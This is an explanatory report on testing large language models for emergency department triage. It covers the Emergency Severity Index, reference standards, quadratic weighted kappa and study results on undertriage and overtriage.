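# Language models as decision support in emergency department triage

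## How emergency triage works and where a language model fits in

Triage is the sorting of patients by how urgently they need care. Emergency departments sort patients when they arrive because patients often come in faster than staff can treat them, and the first to arrive may be the one who can most safely wait. Staff assign each patient an acuity level, usually one of five urgency categories, which sets the order of care. US emergency departments received more than 143 million visits in 2018, according to the Emergency Nurses Association's *Emergency Severity Index Handbook* (2023). Researchers are now testing whether large language models, the software behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can help staff with triage.

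### The triage encounter

The person who assigns the triage level is usually a nurse. Under NHS England's 2022 *Guidance for emergency departments*, a clinician trained in the department's triage system sees the patient face to face, and an initial assessment of some kind should happen within 15 minutes of arrival. In some hospitals, doctors assign the level. *Is Artificial Intelligence Ready for Emergency Department Triage?* (Nedos, Zagalioti and colleagues, 2026) tested seven language models at the university hospital in Thessaloniki, where 25 emergency physicians had assigned the levels.

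A triage assessment should generally take no more than two to five minutes and is not meant to produce a diagnosis, according to the Australasian College for Emergency Medicine's *Guidelines on the Implementation of the Australasian Triage Scale in Emergency Departments* (2023). Johnson, Gillespie and Vance (2018), in *How interruptions affect the triage process in the emergency department*, observed 118 triage interviews and recorded interruptions in 57% of them, most often by other nurses. Two-thirds of the time, the triage nurse stopped the assessment to attend to the interrupter. Reading anything a computer adds to the nurse's screen would take up some of the same few minutes.

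The triage nurse has little information to work with. The patient gives a presenting complaint, the main reason for coming (US papers call it the chief complaint), and a brief history that covers when the problem started, other illnesses and current medicines. The nurse also notes how the patient looks and checks vital signs, mainly heart rate, breathing rate and oxygen saturation, which a clip on the finger measures as a percentage. Laboratory results and scans come later.

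The level then determines who goes next and often which part of the department they go to. Some scales also set maximum waiting times. On the Australasian scale, category 1 patients need immediate treatment, and the recommended maximum waits for categories 2 to 5 are 10, 30, 60 and 120 minutes. The Emergency Severity Index (ESI), which most US departments use, sets no waiting times. On any scale, the level is supposed to depend on the patient and not on the state of the department, but the Emergency Nurses Association warns that colleagues press triage nurses to downgrade patients when beds run short.

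### The four steps of the Emergency Severity Index

According to the handbook, 94% of US emergency departments use ESI, as do many of the language-model studies. Levels run from 1, the most urgent, to 5. The nurse works through up to four questions in a fixed order, stopping after the first or second for the sickest patients.

1. *Does the patient need a life-saving intervention now?* Examples are assisted breathing, defibrillation, and an injection of adrenaline for a severe allergic reaction. Tests do not count, so an urgent brain scan for a suspected stroke is no ground for a yes. A yes means level 1.
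2. *Is this a high-risk situation?* The nurse is looking for someone who could easily deteriorate or whose symptoms point to a condition where time matters, such as chest pain that may come from the heart, or a fever during chemotherapy. New confusion counts, and so does severe pain or distress. A yes means level 2.
3. *How many kinds of resource will the patient need?* The nurse predicts what staff will use before they can decide to admit, transfer or discharge. Kinds count, items do not: a blood count and a urine test are one resource, a blood count and a chest X-ray are two. Intravenous fluids, injected medicines and a specialist's opinion all count. Tablets, splints and repeat prescriptions do not. No resources means level 5, one means level 4, two or more mean level 3.
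4. *Are the vital signs in the danger zone?* For an adult, that is a heart rate above 100 beats a minute, a breathing rate above 20 breaths a minute, or an oxygen saturation below 92%. Children have their own limits by age. A reading in the zone obliges the nurse to reconsider the level.

In an invented example, a 52-year-old man walks in with a five-day cough and says he felt feverish last night. He is alert, talks in full sentences and has little or no pain. He has no lung disease and takes no regular medicines. His temperature is 38.1°C, his heart rate 94, his breathing rate 18 and his oxygen saturation 96%. He needs no life-saving intervention and shows no sign that he is about to get worse quickly, so the answer to each of the first two questions is no. The nurse expects him to need blood tests and a chest X-ray, which count as two resources and put him provisionally at level 3. His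 vital signs are all within the limits, so he stays at level 3 and waits.

If the same patient's oxygen saturation were 90% and nothing else changed, the first three answers would stay the same. At the fourth step, the nurse would move him up to level 2, because the reading is below 92% and nothing in his history explains it. He would then be ahead of everyone at level 3 in the waiting room.

The fourth step requires judgement as well as arithmetic. Suppose the man's saturation were still 96% and his heart rate were 102. In a comparable case in the handbook, a woman of 34 with abdominal pain and vomiting has a heart rate of 102 and otherwise normal readings, and she stays at level 3. But the handbook recommends level 2 for a woman of 72 with advanced lung disease and an infected cat bite. Her saturation of 91% is normal for her, and a nurse could easily attribute her fast pulse and breathing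 to her lungs too, but the steroids she inhales may be damping her response to an infection that has begun to spread. The second step requires just as much judgement. A pain score of 7 out of 10 makes the nurse consider level 2, but a patient with a painful limb injury and intact nerves and circulation can wait with ice and painkillers, while one with kidney-stone pain should not.

Other countries use different triage scales. According to *Validity of the Manchester Triage System in emergency care*, a nurse using that system picks one of 52 flowcharts based on the patient's complaint and works down a ranked list of signs until one fits. That sign determines the urgency category, which has a maximum wait of between 0 and 240 minutes. The Korean Triage and Acuity Scale (KTAS) is a five-level adaptation of the Canadian scale, and *Triage accuracy and causes of mistriage* notes that a patient's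 level affects the treatment fee as well as the wait. France's FRENCH scale (French Emergency Nurses Classification in Hospital) runs from 1 to 5, with level 3 split in two. A model's performance on one scale is weak evidence of its performance on another because the levels can mean different things. For example, an ESI level 4 patient is expected to need one resource, while a Manchester category sets a limit on waiting.

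### Undertriage and overtriage

Undertriage means assigning a less urgent level than the patient needs, and overtriage means assigning a more urgent one. Because level 1 is the most urgent, an undertriaged patient gets a number that is too high.

Undertriage harms the patient who receives the wrong level, while overtriage mostly harms other patients. The undertriaged man with a saturation of 90% sits in the waiting room at level 3 while his pneumonia gets worse. *Over-triage occurs when considering the patient's pain* describes the harm of overtriage in terms of departmental resources. In a crowded department, those resources are a bed and a doctor that another patient was waiting for. The Emergency Nurses Association accepts that some level 2 patients now have to wait for a bed, and each person wrongly placed at level 2 makes that wait longer for the patients who belong there.

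Undertriage is the more alarming error in any single case, but a useful triage tool must also limit overtriage. A program that put every patient at level 2 or above would undertriage almost nobody, but patients would again be seen in roughly the order they arrived. Any accuracy figure for a triage tool should therefore include the rates of both undertriage and overtriage, as should any figure for clinicians, who often assign the wrong level.

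### What a language model receives and returns

A large language model is a program trained on an enormous amount of text to predict what comes next in a passage. Further training enables it to answer questions and follow instructions. Its input and output are both text. For triage, the input is a set of instructions and a description of the patient.

Srirag, Zhao and colleagues (2026) print their full prompt in *LLMs Anchor on Chief Complaint and Fail to Integrate Evidence*. They give the model the ESI rules, tell it to act as an experienced triage nurse and ask for a single number from 1 to 5. They describe the patient through either a finished record written out as text or a conversation between nurse and patient that is cut off at some point. Nedos and colleagues gave the models each patient's age and symptoms, plus vital signs and level of consciousness where the physicians had recorded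 them. They asked for an ESI level, one of 15 clinics or treatment areas, and a 1 or 0 for whether the patient needed admission. Some replies were unusable because the model named a clinic that did not exist or ignored the format. The share of unusable replies ranged from 2.1% of cases for GPT-5 in its "Thinking" mode to 9.6% for DeepSeek v3.1. A hospital system would have to catch such replies before a nurse saw them.

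The wording of the instructions can change the triage level a model assigns. Under the instructions that Srirag and colleagues used, any vital sign in the danger zone automatically moves a level 3 patient up to level 2. A model that followed this rule exactly would put the coughing man with a heart rate of 102 at level 2, but a nurse following the 2023 handbook could reasonably leave him at level 3. Under the same instructions, vital signs are checked only for patients who need two or more resources, whereas the handbook has nurses check them at levels 4 and 5 as well. Some of the disagreement between models and nurses may therefore come from the rules researchers gave the models.

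According to the Emergency Nurses Association, a patient's appearance, effort of breathing, pulse and skin may be all a nurse needs to spot someone in immediate danger, but a model working from text has this information only if someone wrote it down. A finished record, however, includes what the nurse learned by the end of the encounter, so a model that reads it starts with more information than the nurse had at the beginning.

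The sickest patients mostly bypass this process. *Performance of ChatGPT, Gemini and DeepSeek for non-critical triage support* explains that in Korea, patients at KTAS levels 1 and 2 go straight to treatment without the usual triage conversation. Aljohani, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Domain-Adapted Small Language Models for Reliable Clinical Triage*, left comparable patients out of their study of a US children's hospital because most level 1 patients see a physician at once, without deliberation over their level. The realistic role for a language model is in the middle of the scale, distinguishing a level 2 patient who looks well from a level 3 patient, or a level 3 from a level 4.

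Triage software is older than language models. The first machine-learning tools used structured data, meaning fixed fields such as age, heart rate and a coded complaint. Developers trained them on thousands of past visits to predict either the triage level a nurse had given or an outcome such as admission to intensive care. Such a tool returns a probability, which its developers can compare with what later happened to the patients, but it cannot use a remark that doesn't fit one of its fields. Some US departments have used a tool of this type on live patients. Aljohani and colleagues trace the later development from neural networks that could read the free text of triage notes, to larger text models with medical training, to today's language models, which can attempt triage from written instructions without any example cases from the hospital.

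A general-purpose model is flexible, but it has not been fitted to the hospital's own patients, and any confidence it states is itself generated text. The two designs are starting to overlap, though. Aljohani and colleagues further trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on about 117,000 records from one children's hospital. Like the older tools, the resulting model is trained on local data, and it is small enough to run on the hospital's own machines, so patient records stay inside the hospital.

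### Three roles for a tool

The same model could do three different jobs. It could suggest a level to the nurse before she chooses one. It could check the level she has already chosen and flag any mismatch with its own. Or it could decide alone, with its level going straight into the queue.

Advice given before a nurse assigns a triage level can prevent an error, but wrong advice can also sway her. If the model checks her decision afterwards, she makes up her own mind first, but it is difficult to know what to do with a late alarm. For the Emergency Severity Index (ESI), the Emergency Nurses Association wants the assigned level to stand unless the patient's condition changes before a bed is found, and then to change only to a more urgent one. The Australasian College for Emergency Medicine calls for a second triage whenever relevant new information turns up. Under either rule, a check is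 most useful in the first minutes, while the patient is still waiting.

Few of the people who test language models for triage argue that the models should decide alone. Nedos and colleagues conclude that current models suit supervised support and should not act autonomously. In official guidance, the closest thing to autonomous triage is the digital tool at the hospital entrance. NHS England describes tools that patients use to "self-triage" as they arrive, and allows for redirecting a patient to a service elsewhere after contact with either a clinician or such a tool. The hospital site remains responsible for the tool, and trained staff should be on hand to help patients use it.

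This report is about language models that advise a nurse or doctor, or check their decisions, when that clinician has seen the patient and is responsible for the triage level. Chatbots that advise people at home on whether to go to hospital are a different use. Their users have usually not been examined and often have no vital signs to report, and an error may mean that the patient never reaches a triage nurse.

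## What counts as a correct triage level, and how often clinicians reach it

Researchers judge whether a triage level was correct by comparing it with a reference standard, which is a label or an outcome. There is no generally accepted standard for how urgently a patient needed care on arrival, as Wandl, Kellerer and colleagues (2025) note in *Diagnostic test accuracy of the Emergency Severity Index*. Researchers use four substitutes, and the same nurse can score well against one and poorly against another.

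### Four reference standards

The easiest standard to obtain is the level that staff gave the patient at the time. Hospitals hold thousands of these labels, and many language-model studies use those in MIMIC-IV-ED, a public set of de-identified records covering about 425,000 visits to one Boston emergency department. *Subgroup Differences in Agreement Between an Algorithm Guided Large Language Model* (Halıcı, Cesur and Çelik, 2026) compared ChatGPT 5.2 with routine triage in 1,960 adult visits in Kütahya, Türkiye. The model and staff chose the same one of five levels in 71.3% of visits. Halıcı and colleagues describe this as agreement with local practice and warn against reading it as accuracy.

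The warning matters because a model scored against nurses' labels cannot be shown to beat nurses. Suppose the nurses in a department put 70 of every 100 patients at the right level. A model that was right about all 100 would score only 70%, because it would disagree with the nurses about the 30 patients they got wrong, while a model that copied the nurses exactly would score 100%. Real models fall between these extremes, but they still score higher when they repeat nurses' errors. Such a study can show how often a model would agree with a department's usual triage decisions, and for which patients it would not.

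An expert panel can overrule the original nurse. Wong and Wong (2026), in *Multi-Evidence Clinical Reasoning With Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Emergency Triage*, asked two senior nurses, each with more than ten years of emergency experience, to review the triage notes from 236 visits to a Hong Kong hospital. They did not see the category the first nurse had chosen, any test results or any diagnoses. A third senior nurse settled their disagreements. When a panel's label is the standard, both the model and the original nurse can be wrong, so either could be more accurate. But the panel, like a model, has only the first nurse's notes. Its members also learned triage in much the same way as the nurses they are checking, and may miss the same things.

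The third standard is the handbook answer to a vignette, a short written patient case. Each case has a correct level set in advance, so nurses in different countries can take the same test. It shows whether someone applies the rules as intended, but not whether they would have noticed the relevant facts in a noisy waiting area, because the case writer has already picked those out. The mix of patients is also artificial. Of the 30 test cases in version 4 of the ESI handbook, 12 are at level 1 or 2, a far larger share than in a normal department. And because the cases and answers are public, a model may have been trained on them.

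Finally, researchers can judge a triage level by whether the patient later died, went to intensive care or had an operation, or by the tests and treatments used. Wandl and colleagues pooled 27 such studies of ESI, covering 510,777 patients. Most counted levels 1 and 2 as urgent. ESI triage identified about 82% of the patients who died soon afterwards and about the same share of those who went to intensive care.

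Judging a triage level by the patient's outcome avoids relying on anyone's opinion of the level, but it can mislead in other ways. A patient with a severe allergic reaction who gets adrenaline at once may be home by evening, and a standard based on death or intensive care would make a correct level 1 look excessive. Another patient may deteriorate two hours later for reasons nobody could have detected at triage. The level can also affect the outcome, since doctors may order fewer tests for someone the nurse has sent to the area for minor complaints.

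### Quadratic weighted kappa

Raw accuracy, the share of exact matches, counts an error of one level the same as an error of four. It can also be high for a program that only guesses. In a department where 60% of patients are at level 3, a program that always answered "3" would be 60% accurate. Many triage studies therefore report quadratic weighted kappa, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen published in 1968. It measures agreement on an ordered scale, corrects for chance, and penalises large disagreements more than small ones. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance agreement, so the program that always answers "3" would score 0.

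For a scale with k levels, the formula is:

κ = 1 − (Σ wᵢⱼOᵢⱼ) / (Σ wᵢⱼEᵢⱼ), where wᵢⱼ = (i − j)² / (k − 1)²

Oᵢⱼ is the number of patients whom one rater put at level i and the other at level j. Eᵢⱼ is the number expected by chance if each rater assigned levels at random but kept the same total for each level. The weight w is 0 for a match and, on a five-level scale, 1/16 for a difference of one level, 4/16 for two, 9/16 for three and 1 for four.

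In this invented example, two nurses triage the same ten patients, two at each reference level:

| Reference level | Nurse A | Nurse B |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 1 | 1, 2 | 1, 4 |
| 2, 2 | 2, 2 | 2, 2 |
| 3, 3 | 3, 3 | 3, 3 |
| 4, 4 | 4, 4 | 4, 4 |
| 5, 5 | 4, 5 | 2, 5 |

Each nurse is right about eight patients, so both are 80% accurate. The division by 16 cancels out of the formula, leaving the squared distances. Nurse A is one level out twice, which gives 1 + 1 = 2. Nurse B is three levels out twice, which gives 9 + 9 = 18. The chance total comes from pairing each of a nurse's ten levels with each of the ten reference levels. The squared distances of those 100 pairs add up to 340, or an average of 34 for every ten pairs. This figure is the same for both nurses because nurse A used each level as many times as nurse B did. Nurse A's kappa is 1 − 2/34 = 0.94, and nurse B's is 1 − 18/34 = 0.47.

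Kappa does not account for the direction of an error. Nurse B under-triaged a level 1 patient to level 4 and over-triaged a level 5 patient to level 2, and each mistake added 9 to her total. A high kappa therefore doesn't rule out a dangerous pattern of errors. In Kütahya, ChatGPT 5.2 reached a kappa of 0.824 against routine triage but gave a non-urgent level to 37% of the patients whom staff had classed as urgent.

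Kappa also depends on the mix of patients. Suppose eight of ten patients belong at level 3, one at level 2 and one at level 4, and a nurse's only errors are to put one level 3 patient at level 2 and another at level 4. Like nurse A, she is 80% accurate and never more than one level out, but her kappa is only 0.67, because chance alone would produce few large disagreements among such similar patients. Srirag and colleagues used roughly equal numbers of patients at each level, partly to avoid this effect, so their kappas are not directly comparable with those from an ordinary department, where most patients are in the middle levels.

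### How well nurses agree with one another

*Reliability of the emergency severity index* (Mirhaghi, Haydari and colleagues, 2015) combined 19 studies from six countries and found a pooled agreement coefficient of 0.791 for ESI. Expert raters agreed more closely than others. The two senior nurses in Hong Kong, using their local five-category scale, reached a quadratic weighted kappa of 0.887 with each other, and the three clinicians whom Srirag and colleagues tested on simulated conversations scored between 0.887 and 0.943 against the reference labels. Nurses and physicians seem to agree somewhat less. The single-hospital study *Accuracy of the Emergency Department Triage System using the Emergency Severity Index* found a weighted kappa of 0.701 between them.

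By these figures, a model that scores a kappa of about 0.8 against nurses' labels agrees with the nurses about as well as nurses agree with one another. A much higher score could mean that the model has learned one department's habits rather than better triage.

Nurses can also agree with one another and still choose the wrong level. Jordi, Grossmann and colleagues (2015), in *Nurses’ accuracy and self-perceived ability using the Emergency Severity Index triage tool*, gave the 30 handbook cases to 69 triage nurses at four Swiss hospitals. Agreement was good, at 0.78 on Krippendorff's alpha, another chance-corrected measure on which 1 is perfect. But only 59.6% of the nurses' answers matched the handbook. They undertriaged 26.8% and overtriaged 13.6%, and they recognised fewer than half of the level 1 cases. In one level 1 case, a patient with chronic lung disease was feverish and short of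 breath, and 68 of the 69 nurses chose a less urgent level. After the test, 78% of the nurses said they were confident in their ratings.

A study in three other countries found similar results to the Swiss one, so neither translation nor one country's training explains the Swiss result. Mistry and colleagues (2018), whose study JournalFeed's *ESI* summarises, tested 87 nurses in the United States, Brazil and the United Arab Emirates on similar cases. They were 59% accurate overall and 44% accurate on the high-acuity cases, and they too undertriaged about twice as often as they overtriaged.

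### Mistriage in 5.3 million visits

*Evaluation of Version 4 of the Emergency Severity Index* (Sax, Warton and colleagues, 2023) covers 5,315,176 adult visits to 21 hospitals in northern California between 2016 and 2020. Five emergency physicians and three emergency nurses agreed on rules for a computer to judge each triage level from the record of the whole visit. They graded critical events by seriousness. Grade 1 covered death in the department and life-saving interventions within an hour of arrival, including invasive ventilation, transfusion and transfer to intensive care. Grade 2 covered the same events later in the visit, as well as some urgent drugs and breathing support through a mask. Grades 3 and 4 were less serious.

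| Level the nurse gave | Counted as undertriage if the patient had | Counted as overtriage if the patient had |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (not possible) | fewer than two kinds of resource and no grade 1 or 2 event |
| 2 | a grade 1 event | fewer than two kinds of resource |
| 3 | a grade 1 or 2 event | fewer than two kinds of resource |
| 4 | two or more kinds of resource, a hospital admission or an event of any grade | no resources |
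| 5 | any resource, a hospital admission or an event of any grade | (not possible) |

The team refined the rules on more than 400 records. In a final check on 200 more, clinicians assessed the records without seeing the computer's classifications and matched 96% of them.

By these rules, nurses mistriaged 32.2% of visits. They undertriaged 3.3% and overtriaged 28.9%, the reverse of the pattern in the vignettes. The mix of patients partly explains this. Vignettes contain many level 1 and 2 cases, which leave little or no room to overtriage, while 61% of the Californian patients were at level 3. Among patients who had a grade 1 or 2 event, nurses had put 65.9% at level 1 or 2. The rest included stroke patients who had been put at level 4 and later needed clot-dissolving drugs.

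The 32.2% figure does not measure how often nurses made avoidable mistakes, because the rules depend on what the patient turned out to need, which a nurse cannot know for certain on arrival. The rules also leave out pain and distress, which can justify level 2, and specialists' opinions and simple procedures, which ESI counts as resources but the hospitals did not record consistently. If a nurse put a man with a hand injury at level 3 because he would need an X-ray and a surgeon's opinion, and he then had both, the rules would count him as overtriaged. Doctors' habits also affect the score. Sax and colleagues cite earlier research in which emergency physicians differed twofold in the resources they used.

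Error rates were much lower when Sax and colleagues counted only the errors they considered meaningful, such as a level 3 patient who had a grade 2 event, or a level 2 patient who needed no resources. By that count, nurses undertriaged about 1.1% of visits and overtriaged about 7.0%. But the rate of undertriage varied threefold between hospitals, and errors were more common in some groups of patients than in others. All the hospitals used version 4 of ESI, so the rates may not hold for version 5, which came out in 2023.

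### Undertriage and delays in care

*Emergency Department Triage Accuracy and Delays in Care for High-Risk Conditions* (Sax, Warton and colleagues, 2025), a later study by the same research group, examined whether undertriage delayed treatment. It covered 5,929 patients from the same hospitals with one of three dangerous diagnoses: bleeding around the brain (subarachnoid haemorrhage), a tear in the wall of the body's main artery (aortic dissection), or a major heart attack of the kind that shows on an electrocardiogram (ECG). By the rules of the earlier study, nurses had undertriaged 36.7% of them. This figure overstates the problem, because at least 939 of the 2,175 undertriaged patients were at level 2 and counted as errors only because the rules put them at level 1.

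Undertriaged patients with bleeding around the brain waited 2.4 minutes longer for a doctor to order a head scan, a difference that Sax and colleagues think may not matter clinically. Among those with an order for blood-pressure medicine, the order came 33.3 minutes later. For undertriaged patients with an arterial tear, the scan order came 8.9 minutes later, the order for a drug to slow the heart came 17.6 minutes later, and the stay in the department was 64 minutes longer. The estimates adjust for age, vital signs, presenting complaint and other factors, but an illness that is hard to recognise could by itself lead to both a lower triage level and slower treatment. Only about half of these patients came in with the typical symptom, which is headache for the bleeding and chest pain for the tear.

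For heart attacks, undertriage made almost no difference to how quickly clinicians ordered the first tests. Triage nurses at these hospitals follow a rapid-ECG protocol, and the typical patient had an ECG ordered within five minutes whatever the triage level. A simple rule for one symptom can evidently protect patients from the effects of a wrong triage level, so a triage tool has most to offer where no such rule exists.

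The study also showed that its scoring rules identified overtriage poorly. When two physicians reviewed 50 of the records by hand, they agreed with more than 95% of the "undertriaged" and "correct" labels but with fewer than half of the "overtriaged" ones. Some patients labelled "overtriaged" had rightly received level 1 because ambulance crews had already diagnosed a heart attack, but they passed through the department too quickly for anything critical to happen there. Sax and colleagues dropped the overtriaged patients from the analysis.

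### Doctors, nurses and ChatGPT-3.5 in Vilnius

In an early direct comparison of staff and a language model from Vilnius University Hospital, 44 nurses and six doctors used the Manchester scale to sort written cases drawn from 110 published reports, and ChatGPT-3.5 sorted the same cases. Healthcare in Europe's *Triaging patients* reported the results in October 2025, after Renata Jukneviciene presented them at a European congress. Doctors were 70.6% accurate, nurses 65.5% and the model 50.4%. In the most urgent category, the model was more accurate than the nurses (27.3% against 9.3%), partly because it put more cases in that category (29% of all cases, compared with 9% for the nurses).

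The model's score is now only of historical interest, because ChatGPT-3.5 dates from 2022 and several generations of models have replaced it. The staff scores still indicate how hard the Manchester scale is to apply on paper, but the doctors' score comes from six people, and the news report does not explain how the researchers decided which category was correct.

### What a fair comparison needs

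A fair test gives the clinician and the model the same information, but in most studies the nurse saw the patient and the model read a text. Researchers can give the nurse only the text, as a study in Vilnius did, but that tests her on a task she does not normally do. After seeing their own results, Jordi and colleagues doubted that written cases were the best way to measure nurses' skill.

The model and the clinician also need to decide at the same point in the patient's visit, which they don't when the model reads a completed record. They should have the same time limit. The Swiss nurses had an hour for 30 cases, or two minutes each, which is close to the pace of real triage, but they had a printed copy of the algorithm and no queue of patients. Wong and Wong's system took about a minute per case but could start only after a nurse had written the note.

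The reference standard has to be independent of both the model and the clinicians. *Evaluating a Large Language Model for Emergency Triage Using Synthetic Clinical Dialogues* (Albalawi, Alotaibi and colleagues, 2026) compared GPT-5.2 with two emergency nurses on the same 50 cases, each with vital signs and a conversation between nurse and patient. The model reached a weighted kappa of 0.902, and the nurses reached 0.833 and 0.838. However, another model, GPT-4.1, had written the conversations to fit the correct answer. Its instructions included the reference level and a description of how patients at each level behave. A level 1 patient might barely respond, while a level 5 patient mostly wanted reassurance. In the full set of 1,000 cases, adding the conversations raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 41.8% to 71.1%, even though the paper reports that they mostly rephrased facts already in the records.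 Albalawi and colleagues credit the richer context for the gain, but hints about the level are at least as likely an explanation.

Wong and Wong came closer to a fair test. Besides using the panel's labels, they graded how severe each patient's illness turned out to be, without knowing what the nurse or the model had decided, and then scored both on the same 226 patients. Of the 130 who proved to need substantial treatment or admission, the original nurses had put 117 in the top three categories and the model put 124 there. The nurses and the model did about equally well at keeping the remaining patients out of those categories. This design allows a model to outperform nurses, and on this measure it did, though by seven patients at a single hospital. However, the nurses had decided with the patient in front of them, while the model read the notes they wrote. To remove that difference, researchers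 would have to record the conversation between nurse and patient as it happens, and ask both nurse and model for a triage level at the same point.

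## How accurately models assign acuity from completed records

In most tests of language models for triage, researchers give a model what staff wrote down during past visits and compare its triage level with the one that staff or a panel assigned. Quadratic weighted kappas from these tests range from below 0.2 to about 0.9, and differences in test design explain much of that range.

### Seven general-purpose models in Thessaloniki

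In the largest test, Nedos and colleagues ran 39,375 visits from June 2024 to July 2025 through seven models released in 2025. Each model received the same prompt through its public interface, with default settings. The reference standard was the ESI level an emergency physician assigned on arrival.

| Model | Quadratic weighted kappa | Exact agreement | Average difference in level |
|---|---|---|---|
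| DeepSeek v3.1 | 0.467 | 59.4% | −0.22 |
| Gemini 2.5 | 0.465 | 43.6% | −0.38 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.402 | 48.0% | −0.46 |
| Qwen 3 | 0.304 | 36.7% | −0.67 |
| Grok 4.0 | 0.261 | 34.2% | −0.74 |
| GPT-5 Thinking | 0.258 | 39.5% | −0.26 |
| GPT-5 Instant | 0.176 | 40.1% | −0.15 |

A negative difference means the model chose more urgent levels than the physicians did. In the paper's abstract, Claude Sonnet 4 has the same kappa as DeepSeek, but the results section lists the lower figure shown here. A comparison of the two models on identical patients supports the lower figure. None of the seven models came near the kappa of about 0.8 that nurses typically reach with one another.

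All seven models overtriaged on average. Earlier models did too. In *Evaluating Large Language Model‐Assisted Emergency Triage* (Ben Haim, Saban and colleagues, 2024), GPT-4 gave 100 consecutive adults a median ESI level of 2, while nurses and a senior clinician gave them a median of 3.

Errors in opposite directions can cancel out in an average, though. GPT-5 Instant had the smallest average difference but also the lowest kappa, so many of its levels must have been too urgent and many others not urgent enough. When the models predicted which patients needed admission, GPT-5 Instant identified fewer than a quarter of those the physicians admitted. Qwen 3 identified about 79% of them, but it also predicted admission for about 43% of the patients the physicians did not admit. Claude Sonnet 4 did best, correctly identifying about 75% of admissions and 76% of non-admissions.

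Nedos and colleagues scored the models' choice of clinic or treatment area with F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that is high only if a model sends a clinic most of the patients who belong there and few who don't. Claude Sonnet 4, again the best model, scored 0.872 for ophthalmology and 0.849 for paediatrics. It scored only 0.185 for the shock room, which takes the sickest patients, and 0.235 for the fast track, which takes minor cases. It sent many of these patients to internal medicine.

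Nedos and colleagues suspect that missing vital signs and other undocumented cues caused the weak results. This explanation is doubtful for the shock room, because they also report that staff mostly skipped vital signs for patients who were clearly not urgent. The prompt may have contributed as much. It listed the shock room and the fast track alongside 13 specialties without explaining who belonged in them, so a model could reasonably have sent a patient in shock after a heart attack to cardiology. The study therefore does not show whether the models failed to identify how sick these patients were or identified it and chose a specialty anyway.

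### Looking up guidelines and past cases

The Thessaloniki prompt instructed the models to apply ESI but did not include the ESI rules or any examples of the hospital's triage decisions. Retrieval software can supply both without retraining the model, by looking up relevant documents and adding them to the prompt. Wong and Wong built such a system in Hong Kong around DeepSeek-V3, first released in December 2024. The system works in five steps, shown here with the coughing 52-year-old from the first section.

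1. *Summary.* The model condenses the nurse's note into a short standard description of the man's complaint, vital signs and background.
2. *Guideline search.* The model reads a list of section titles and synopses from the Hong Kong triage guidelines and picks up to two sections, perhaps the one on breathing problems. Its instructions favour life-threatening conditions and abnormal vital signs.
3. *Specialty.* The model predicts which one or two specialties are likely to treat him, such as general medicine.
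4. *Case search.* From 3,000 past visits to the same hospital, the software keeps those with the same age group and specialty, then finds the few most similar to his summary. To compare them, a second model turns each summary into a list of numbers, so that summaries with similar meanings get similar numbers.
5. *Decision.* The model works out three provisional categories, one from the general category definitions, one from the guideline sections and one from the past cases. It then settles on a final category and explains its choice.

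Wong and Wong compared this system with the same model given only the category definitions. On 236 visits, retrieval raised the model's kappa with the panel's labels from 0.801 to 0.902 and its accuracy from 54.2% to 80.2%. The kappa with retrieval was about the same as the kappa between the two senior nurses on the panel. Retrieval also raised kappa in single runs with two other models, from 0.840 to 0.890 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and from 0.778 to 0.890 for GPT-4o.

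Most of the retrieval system's gain came from less overtriage. Wong and Wong grouped the five categories into three bands: immediate (categories 1 and 2), urgent (3) and non-urgent (4 and 5). By that grouping, the prompt-only model overtriaged 28.8% of patients and the retrieval system 12.7%. Undertriage barely changed, with four patients undertriaged by the prompt-only model and three by the retrieval system. The published rates imply that the prompt-only model put all 46 immediate patients in the right band, and that the four it undertriaged were urgent patients it called non-urgent. The three that the retrieval system undertriaged were all immediate patients it called urgent. Three patients are too few to establish a pattern, but a larger trial should test whether a system that overtriages less also undertriages more of the sickest patients.

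The system agreed with the panel more closely when it looked up only past cases than when it looked up only guideline sections. The cases helped most in categories 3 and 4, where most patients are, and the guidelines helped most in category 1. Agreement also rose as the case database grew from 1,000 to 3,000 visits. No one had checked the categories in that database, so the system probably learned the hospital's habits and mistakes along with good triage. Another hospital would need to build its own database and test the system there.

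This problem affects the comparison with the original nurses less, because that comparison used what later happened to the patients. Of the patients who needed substantial treatment or admission, the nurses put 13 in the two lowest categories, the prompt-only model put 8 there, and the retrieval system put 6. The retrieval system also did better than the nurses on a combined score that gave dangerous errors more weight, but the difference was small enough to be due to chance. Only 13 patients had the most severe kind of illness, and the nurses and both versions of the model kept all of them out of the lowest categories.

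Retrieval has worked less well with other documents. In *Evaluating large language model workflows in clinical decision support for triage* (Gaber, Shaik and colleagues, 2025), a search through 30 million abstracts of medical papers raised the accuracy of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, only from 64.4% to 65.75% on 2,000 cases from Boston. At a US children's hospital, Aljohani and colleagues gave models sections of the ESI handbook. GPT-4o then disagreed with the nurses less often (48% of cases, down from 57%), but the small model Qwen2.5-7B disagreed more often (68%, up from 52%), mainly because it overtriaged more. Neither study gave the models similar past cases from the same hospital, which had helped most in Hong Kong.

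### Training a model on local records

A hospital can also train a model on its nurses' past decisions. Aljohani and colleagues did this with Qwen2.5-7B (released September 2024), using decisions from a children's hospital, and tested the model on 353 other visits there. They also tested GPT-4o (released May 2024) and some older kinds of software on those visits.

| Model | Disagreed with the nurse | Undertriage | Overtriage |
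|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 57.0% | 7.4% | 49.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B before training | 51.7% | 20.7% | 31.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B after training | 25.9% | 13.4% | 12.5% |
| BERT (a 2018 text model) after training | 29.3% | 12.2% | 17.1% |
| Random forest (decision trees) | 33.0% | 23.9% | 9.1% |

Training halved the small model's disagreement with the nurses, to well below that of GPT-4o, a far larger model. But GPT-4o undertriaged less. In 2.3% of all cases, it gave a less urgent level to a child whom nurses had put at level 2, compared with 6.3% for the trained model. A hospital more worried about missed emergencies than about crowding might prefer GPT-4o's errors, although it overtriaged half of all patients and so would be of little use for sorting them.

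The trained language model's lead over the older software, BERT, is also small. Its rating matched the nurse's for about 12 more children, and its score is the best from ten successive stages of training. This suggests that most of the improvement came from the local data rather than the newer kind of model.

The test cases were easier than ordinary ones because Aljohani and colleagues chose visits with unusually complete notes and excluded mental-health cases and the level 1 patients who bypass triage. The levels assigned by nurses were also an uncertain standard. When physicians reviewed the first 100 test cases, they agreed with the nurse in 74%, the same rate as the trained model. Above that rate, closer agreement with the nurses may not mean better triage.

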